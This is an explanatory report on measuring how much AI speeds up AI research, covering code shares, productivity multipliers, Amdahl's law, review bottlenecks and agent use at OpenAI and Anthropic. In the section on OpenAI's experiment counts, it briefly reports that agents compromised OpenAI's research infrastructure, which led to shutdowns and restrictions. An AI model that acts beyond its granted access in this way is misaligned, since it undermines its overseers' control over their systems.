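# Is AI Speeding Up AI Research? The Evidence and the Missing Multiplier

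## What it would mean for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems, including choosing which ideas to pursue, running experiments and training the models that companies release. Since about 2025, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) have handed a growing part of this work to the models themselves. They do this mainly through coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. How much this speeds up AI research affects how soon more capable systems arrive. The natural measure of the speedup is a research multiplier, the ratio of the pace of AI research with AI assistance to its pace without, given the same computing power and staff. A multiplier of 2 would mean that researchers do in one year what would otherwise take them two.

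Most of the figures that companies publish are not multipliers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026. Yet a month earlier, the company had described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, in a passage that Kwa (2026) quotes from the safety document for its Mythos Preview model. In July 2026, Anthropic still judged that its newer Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration of this kind. These statements can all be true because improving the models takes a great deal of work besides writing code.

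### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides that work into over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. It made its own list because it found O\*NET's entry for computer researchers far too vague to be useful.

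Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone first has to decide that the idea deserves people and computing power over other ideas. The team then designs an experiment and the supporting engineering, and builds the code and datasets. Next it trains and tests models, while watching for runs that go wrong and keeping the hardware working. It analyses the results to find out whether the new mix or something else improved the score. Finally it shares the finding with colleagues, whose feedback shapes the next decision.

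Code comes mainly from the build phase, so the code share, meaning the fraction of new or merged code attributable to AI, can approach 100% while people still do nearly all of the deciding. Epoch AI also rates each of its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement, though it concedes that the ratings are quite subjective. Even perfect ratings would show only where AI does the work, not how much sooner the work gets done. An automated laboratory might also skip some tasks altogether, such as writing memos, which AI systems may not need to send each other.

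### From code to capability

Turning a figure about code into a research multiplier requires tracing the effect from code written to tasks finished, then to each researcher's output, to research results, and finally to the models' capability. Some of the effect can be lost at each step.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished tasks, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked back at a trial METR ran in early 2025. The ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Somebody also has to check the code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck as the volume has grown.

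Finishing more tasks, in turn, raises a researcher's output only to the extent that those tasks make up the working week and are worth doing. A researcher who spends half the week in meetings and arguing about what to try next will still spend that half the same way even if AI speeds up the coding.

Even a productive researcher needs experiments to get results, and experiments require computing power and may fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a bottleneck that may matter more as others shrink, and notes that a failure at any stage can constrain the whole research process. If the available machines can run only one experiment a day, a researcher who can now prepare three a day gains little.

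A good result still has to improve a released model. Researchers have to integrate the winning idea into a main training run, where an effect found on small models may weaken or vanish. Anthropic had this problem when Claude agents did very well on an open question in AI safety but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The meaning of "capability" is a further difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow gains on benchmarks of AI research from broad gains on economically valuable tasks, and the narrow gains can happen without the broad ones.

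The same paper models net acceleration as depending on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, so an elasticity below 1 shrinks the effect, and several in a row shrink it considerably. For example, Kwa's own estimate for Anthropic starts from the company's report that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83, if AI helps only with coding. To convert this into the pace of progress, Kwa applies an exponent of 0.55, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because progress depends on compute as well as labour. The pace therefore rises by a factor of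 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77.

Eight times as much code thus means less than twice the pace. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy as the old, which is Kwa's central figure and one he calls "sketchy", the same arithmetic gives a speedup of about 1.5 times. If AI speeds up everything other than coding by 1.3 times and the code is no wordier, the speedup is about 1.9 times. Anthropic's assessment is therefore compatible with the eightfold increase in code, though these calculations don't prove it right. The half-time share is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, the 0.55 is an argued estimate, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

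### Time, output, value and pace

Uplift is the ratio of what a person or team produces with AI to what they would produce without it. Much of the confusion about uplift arises because people don't specify what they are measuring. It may be the time saved on a given task, the amount produced (lines of code, experiments, papers), the value of that output, or the pace at which models improve.

In a May note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) uses a small example to distinguish the first three. In an eight-hour day, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. If the engineer still splits the day equally between the two kinds of work, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

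Pull requests now take half the time, and the engineer produces twice as many. The old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The rise in value lies between those two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 1.41 times. So 2, 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33 are all accurate measures of the same change in one working day.

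The gap widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. In METR's second version, a pull request that took five hours before AI takes one hour with it. Pull requests are then five times as fast, but the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks.

This ordering holds generally under certain assumptions. Uplift on the old tasks understates the gain in value because it leaves out the benefit of moving time towards tasks that AI has made faster, while uplift on the new tasks overstates it because people without AI would have chosen a different mix of tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the inequality for someone who divides their time to get the most value, assuming that doing twice as much of every task would double the value. Real people misjudge how much AI helps them, or use it because they enjoy it, so the ordering can fail in practice.

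The extreme case is what METR's researchers call a "Cadillac task", one that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. AI had cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like these, the time saved can overstate the value gained by an arbitrarily large factor.

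The new tasks still have value. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fall in errors is a real benefit, but the four years are a poor measure of it because the company would probably never have had a person do the work.

Workers seem to distinguish between speed and value when asked. In a February to April survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found median self-reported gains of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the wording of the question. Even an accurate figure for value would describe only individual workers, and the pace of progress would still depend on compute and the other constraints on building better models.

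### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing puts a limit on what partial speed-ups can do. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that AI can speed up and s the factor by which that share gets faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 60% of the work runs 4 times faster, the total time falls to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the original, so the whole runs about 1.8 times faster. To double the overall speed, that 60% would have to run 6 times faster. Even if it took no time at all, the remaining 40% would limit the overall speed-up to 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

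| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 4 times faster | Whole job, if it runs 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at the research tasks it can do, increasing the share of tasks it can do matters more than making it faster. So it matters a lot whether AI can take over deciding and analysing as well as building.

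The share p refers to time before AI, and it is easy to use the current share by mistake. METR (2026), in a February analysis of its own staff's work logs, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent at 4 times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken sixteen hours out of a total of twenty, so p is 0.8 and the overall speedup is 2.5. Using coding's current share of the day, 0.5, would give 1.6. The 2.5 figure is still based on the tasks people do now that they have AI, so it has the upward bias already described. Cunningham (2025) recommends recording how people divide their time both before and after AI arrives, because the change shows how readily they swap one kind of work for another.

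Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of tasks and the size of the untouched part stay fixed. With p measured before AI, it gives exactly METR's uplift on old tasks, so it tends to understate the gain in value when people can rearrange their work. It overstates the speed-up if the untouched part grows. If extra code review in the 60% example raises the untouched part from 0.4 to 0.5 of the original time, the overall speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

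### What a reproducible multiplier needs

All of these ratios compare what happened with what would have happened without AI assistance, which nobody observes directly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding this comparison is. On one straightforward reading, "4x more productive" means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who work four hours for every hour they work now, without burnout and without AI. Few people who give such a figure are likely to have had that comparison in mind.

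A multiplier that others could reproduce would first need a defined outcome. One candidate is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a given score takes half as much compute this year as last, efficiency has doubled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the 14 metrics it proposes for tracking the automation of AI research. It is a much closer measure of progress than the amount of code written, but it depends on the choice of test, and tests soon become too easy for AI systems.

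It would also need a stated counterfactual and some way to estimate it. "Without AI" may mean without any AI or without the newest model, and the two give different answers. Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code compares two periods, and much besides AI may have changed between them. Randomised trials address that problem by assigning some tasks to be done with AI and others without, but they have become harder to run. In a February update on its own trials, METR (2026) reports that more developers now say they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore tend to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most.

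Other inputs also affect the pace of research. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so AI cannot account for the whole rise. Separating the causes would require records of compute, headcount and how researchers spend their time, all of which are among Chan and colleagues' metrics.

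Lastly, people outside the company would need to be able to check the data and repeat the calculation. Kwa could not do this for Anthropic's finding of less than a doubling, because Anthropic has not published its method. Companies may be unwilling to publish everything, since some of the figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could share such figures with a limited group, such as outside auditors or key government decision makers.

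## How much code AI writes at AI companies

AI companies publish the share of their code written by AI more readily than any other figure about their own use of AI. The shares reported by Google and Anthropic have both risen from low levels to three quarters or more, but the two companies count different things.

### Google's share of new code

Google's figures come from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. On an earnings call in October 2024, he said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company (McKenna, 2024). The figure had reached about 30% in 2025, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). In April 2026, Pichai wrote that it was 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. In *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, Singh quotes him describing the code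 as "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

We can't tell from that wording whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes. We also can't tell how it classifies a line that AI wrote and an engineer then edited, or one that an engineer began and an autocomplete tool finished. The 25% and the 75% may therefore measure different kinds of contribution, because AI help with code often meant autocomplete in 2024, whereas by 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who direct autonomous agents. "Approved by engineers" means that a person accepted the code, but not necessarily that they read it closely.

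The figure also covers all new code at Google, including code for search, advertising and the Chrome browser, so even if 75% is exact, the share could be different on the teams that build Google's AI models. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the timings in Pichai's account "pretty impossible to fact-check". Semafor also reported that Meta had a target of similar levels by the middle of 2026, which isn't evidence of what Meta achieved.

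Google has made two claims that come closer to measuring speed or output. Pichai wrote in April that engineers and agents together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. That figure comes from a single project, which Google chose to report. Later, on the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, he said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The article gives no baseline. If Pichai was comparing Argon with Google's previous model, the 35% is only the most recent part of a longer increase.

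### Anthropic's share of merged code

Anthropic counts only lines of code merged into its production codebase. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of those lines before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%.

Anthropic's leaders have nevertheless said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, and press coverage of the same essay has used both numbers. According to a footnote by Anthropic, the leaders' figure is an estimate that includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production, while the measured figure excludes that code. The measured figure is also conservative because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and because the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other software as well as human work.

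Whether code generated by ordinary software tools is counted can by itself account for much of the gap. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, such tools generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude's share is 82% of all the lines, but 91% if the tool-generated lines are excluded.

Researchers often write a short script to test an idea, run it a few times and abandon it. A count of production code includes little of this work, though for AI research it may be more interesting than the code that is counted. The 90% figure covers it, but is only an estimate by people who run the company.

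### Eight times as much code per engineer

Anthropic also reports how much code its engineers merge, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026.

The essay gives two baselines for its eightfold rise. Its body compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Its opening says that engineers on average ship 8 times as much per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Output was flat until the end of 2024, so 2024 alone gives the same baseline as 2021 through 2024, but including 2025 changes it. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as before, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Both statements can be true if Anthropic means the period up to the start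 of 2025.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count. But wordy AI-written code can still inflate it.

If an engineer merged one unit of code in 2024, the eightfold rise means the same engineer now merges eight, and the 80% share means Claude wrote at least 6.4 of them. Even if Claude had replaced every line that people used to write, that would account for only one of its units. The other 5.4 or more are code that Anthropic's engineers would not have produced at their 2024 rate. Some of it, like the 800 error fixes of April 2026, is work that nobody would have done without AI, and a count of lines doesn't measure its value.

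### The cost of checking it

Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though Anthropic says not all staff agree. The essay gives no figures for how long changes wait for review or how many of them a human still reads.

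*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for another company, a mid-sized firm that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

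By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of human reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

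He and colleagues conclude only that they see no sudden drop in quality. Developers still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and reverted a roughly constant share of them. But the merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic, and reverts don't capture slow damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

Some evidence suggests that people at AI developers also review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source code repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests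 showed traceable AI use. That is far below the shares Google and Anthropic report, but outsiders can only count AI code that leaves a recognisable mark, and companies keep their most important code private.

### How much of the gain is due to AI

The doubling at He and colleagues' company, like Anthropic's eightfold rise, comes from comparing two periods. The researchers also knew when each developer started using AI, so they could compare the change in each developer's output after that date with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a reorganisation or a holiday.

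On this comparison, AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then grew as they used it more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

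A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers stress that none of their checks shows how much the extra code accomplishes.

### From code to released software

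Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, and used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to determine when each adopted an AI tool. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared the two over 30 weeks.

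The gains shrink at each stage of production. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone), developers changed 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes), opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. They published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions of a program that people can install.

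The researchers checked whether people adopt new tools when they are already busy. They applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect. For Docker, a tool for packaging software that may itself make developers more productive, they found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so busy periods can't explain most of the effect.

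To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output rises by a factor G:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the elasticity of the next stage's output with respect to its input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily additional code can make up for scarce human effort. The researchers' results fit a σ of 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the amount of code multiplies the next stage's output by 1.21. Eight times as much code multiplies it by 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it beyond that.

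The number of new apps rose in most of the four software marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

### What carries over to a frontier developer

In one of these results, developers who adopted agents that work alongside them changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but published only 1.2 times as many releases. This matters for interpreting Anthropic's figure, because an eightfold rise in code can come with only a small rise in finished products.

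The comparison is loose because Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, and many of their developers wrote little code before. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as a 200% gain. These agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged about 20 commits a week, and by 217% among the least active quarter. Professional engineers at a frontier AI company probably resemble the most active group.

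Other differences suggest that a frontier developer may gain more than these studies found. Its staff can use models before the public can, and better models seem to bring larger gains. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the rise in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Gains are also larger in newer code. A study by He and colleagues found a 44% gain in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the gain was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's code dates from 2021 at the earliest.

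The biggest difference is that a frontier developer writes much of its code to run experiments and train models, so it doesn't need to win customers for each new tool. A few hundred lines that make a training run more efficient may be worth more than a hundred released apps. But such code needs computing power, which was not the constraint in either study. The two studies therefore show that a large increase in code can lead to a smaller increase in finished products, but they don't measure how much of the increase carries through to better AI models.

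### Why a code share is not a multiplier

If AI writes 75% of a company's code, the company produces four times as much code as its people write. This would amount to a fourfold speedup only if people still wrote as much code as they did before and every AI-written line were as useful as one written by a person.

A team that used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand could reach a 75% AI share in two ways. AI could write 75 of those 100 lines, leaving the total unchanged, or the team could keep writing 100 lines by hand while AI adds another 300, quadrupling the total. The share is the same in both cases because it measures only the code that exists now. Calculating a multiplier also requires knowing how much code the team would have written without AI.

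If people write as much code as before, the total volume rises by a factor of 1/(1 − AI's share of the code). Three sources report figures to compare with this. In one, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. In *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), they estimate that this raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%.

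| Code | AI share | Volume if people wrote as much as before | Volume reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions in the US (Daniotti and colleagues) | 29% | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| Pull requests at one company (He and colleagues) | about 90% | 10 times | 1.46 times |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | over 80% | over 5 times | 8 times |

The last column mixes different measures. The first two entries are estimates of AI's effect on contributions and pull requests, while Anthropic's compares lines of code per engineer in two periods. Still, the company with the highest share has a far smaller gain than the formula implies, and Anthropic reports a larger gain with a somewhat lower share.

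Because AI makes code easy to produce, its share of the code can also rise without a matching gain in what the software does. If AI writes 60 lines and people write 40, AI's share is 60%. If AI then uses 120 lines to do the same job, its share rises to 75%. People also ask for more code when it takes them little effort. According to figures that Anthropic cites, developers made about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025, but by mid-2026 they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year.

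AI's share of code also can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less informative as it approaches that limit. If AI writes 95% of a company's code, the company's output could double or stop growing, and the share would barely change.

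## How much research work is handed to agents

Coding agents now do much more than write code. For example, they fix broken infrastructure and monitor training runs, and a count of merged lines leaves out most of this work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published broader figures. OpenAI mainly reported how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. Anthropic rated how autonomously its Claude models carry out each kind of research task.

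### Agent running time at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of agent running time, for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months.

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they get done, so it may not be equivalent to three additional researchers, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that runs around the clock accumulates three agent-workdays every day, so the figure amounts to roughly one agent per person running day and night, or three running alongside each person during office hours.

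An agent-workday can be worth much less than a day of a person's work, or much more. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug for two hours each and keeps the best fix, they use a whole agent-workday on a bug a colleague might have fixed in an hour. But Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours, or a quarter of an agent-workday, it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

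The typical researcher's use may also be far from the average. In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run trained models. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If nine people in a team of ten each used one agent-workday a day and the tenth used 22, the team would average 3.1. OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, counting agents started by other agents.

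The dollar amounts are based on the API prices that outside customers pay, not on OpenAI's own computing costs. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. One metric that Chan and colleagues propose is the capital share of AI research spending, which is the share spent on things such as computing power rather than on people. Calculating it for OpenAI would require the company's computing costs and payroll. A rising share would suggest that OpenAI finds agents worth their cost, but it wouldn't show how much sooner its research gets done.

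In all these figures, "researcher" means everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the median may not describe the people who design experiments. The figures also leave out some agent use, because the tools change faster than OpenAI can track them.

### What OpenAI's researchers use agents for

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. Token use rose in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning remains a very small share of the agents' output.

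Tokens measure the amount of text, which is a poor guide to its importance. A decision to drop one line of research for another may fit in a sentence, while the code to test the new idea runs to thousands of lines. An agent that watches a training run all night can also produce a lot of text without finding anything wrong. The small share of tokens used for planning is therefore weak evidence that agents have little influence on plans. OpenAI describes more directly who makes the decisions. It says people choose what the research should aim at, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

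OpenAI's researchers also seem to ask each other for technical help less often. Daily posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where they seek support from other teams, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements. These declines are better evidence of saved labour than running time is, because the people who used to answer questions can now do something else. OpenAI does not estimate how many hours this saves.

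An Anthropic employee said that asking Claude for a small favour is faster than asking a colleague, but called each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration". If researchers pick up ideas while helping each other, they may exchange fewer ideas when they ask each other fewer questions.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research results than the number of tokens or questions. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was rising. But OpenAI's compute was growing too, which may have contributed.

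The timing of the record is another reason for caution, because the number of experiments can reach a record even while restrictions hold back work on a company's newest model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it added further restrictions on its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers had apparently moved much of their work to models they could still use.

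OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks. It still says the findings fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a later OpenAI essay, argues for tracking the models themselves by measuring how well they predict the next token of text.

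### How often agents succeed

OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that works as an agent, to check whether agents were doing what researchers asked. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups.

OpenAI's success rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of those rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. These minimums keep a handful of sessions from distorting the trend, but excluding uncertain outcomes can change the rate itself. If 50 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in exploratory research than in repairing a program that either runs or doesn't, so the published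 rates may be more representative of repairs.

Agents often have human help when they succeed. In the last six months of OpenAI's data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group. A one-sentence hint counts the same as an hour spent fixing the agent's work, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the researcher's time the agent saved.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks, such as the crashing training jobs, have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

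The two companies' rates are not comparable, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in. Suppose that in 100 sessions an agent finishes 40 without correction and 30 after a correction, fails in 20 and leaves 10 with an unclear result. The success rate is 40% under Anthropic's rule and 78% under OpenAI's, which counts 70 of the 90 sessions with a clear result. The companies also group tasks differently, OpenAI by how long a person would need and Anthropic by how open-ended the problem is.

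Anthropic's rule is the stricter of the two, which makes its 76% more impressive, but the figure depends on one Claude model detecting when another has failed. The judge may miss the same plausible mistakes as the agent. A session that looks successful can also contain a bug that is only found a week later.

Staff at both companies choose which tasks to give to agents, and those choices can bias the trend in success rates in either direction. Success rates rise if people learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, even if the agents haven't improved. They can stay flat while agents improve if people give them harder problems. Sorting tasks by difficulty removes only some of this bias, because tasks in the same group still differ. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can make its rates fluctuate in the short term, although a 50-point rise is hard to explain by fluctuation alone.

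### OpenAI's automated research intern

Along with these figures, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had reached the goal "according to its own metrics". A larger problem is that the definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. A system that completes one in four three-day tasks after several corrections could arguably qualify, and so could one that nearly always succeeds after a single instruction.

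OpenAI's data on use and success make it plausible that agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, as the definition requires. Its evidence on longer tasks is weaker, because the intervention rate it gives in its text is for tasks of 4–8 hours, which is at most one working day. Anthropic's account of the crashing jobs shows that an agent can sometimes do two or three days of work, but a single success chosen by the company doesn't show how often agents succeed.

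OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders could more easily judge whether it has met that goal if it published in advance the tasks, the required success rate and the amount of human help it will allow.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has tried to rate its research as a whole. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published on 17 September, presents figures on the company's use of AI in research, its oversight of agents and its allocation of compute. The most widely reported figure is from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, according to which Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

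The index uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation levels (AL). Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the two levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at AL5. It placed 26% of the work at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so more than 64% must be at AL3. Claude therefore still does most of its research work at Anthropic under close direction.

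IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including workplace messages on Slack, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

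This measure covers far more of the research process than the share of code does, but it depends on what the records contain. Agents leave detailed logs, whereas two researchers who settle on an experiment over lunch may leave no record, so the sample could miss some work that people do without AI. The tasks also date from July 2026, so they may include work that people took on only because Claude made it quick. A list drawn from February's records might give a different share.

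The share also depends on how much weight each task gets. If a team does 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them, Claude leads 26% by count. But if those 26 would take a person an hour each and the other 74 would take ten hours each, Claude leads only 3.4% of the work by human time. Weighting tasks by their importance to the final model would give a third figure, and someone would have to judge how important each task was.

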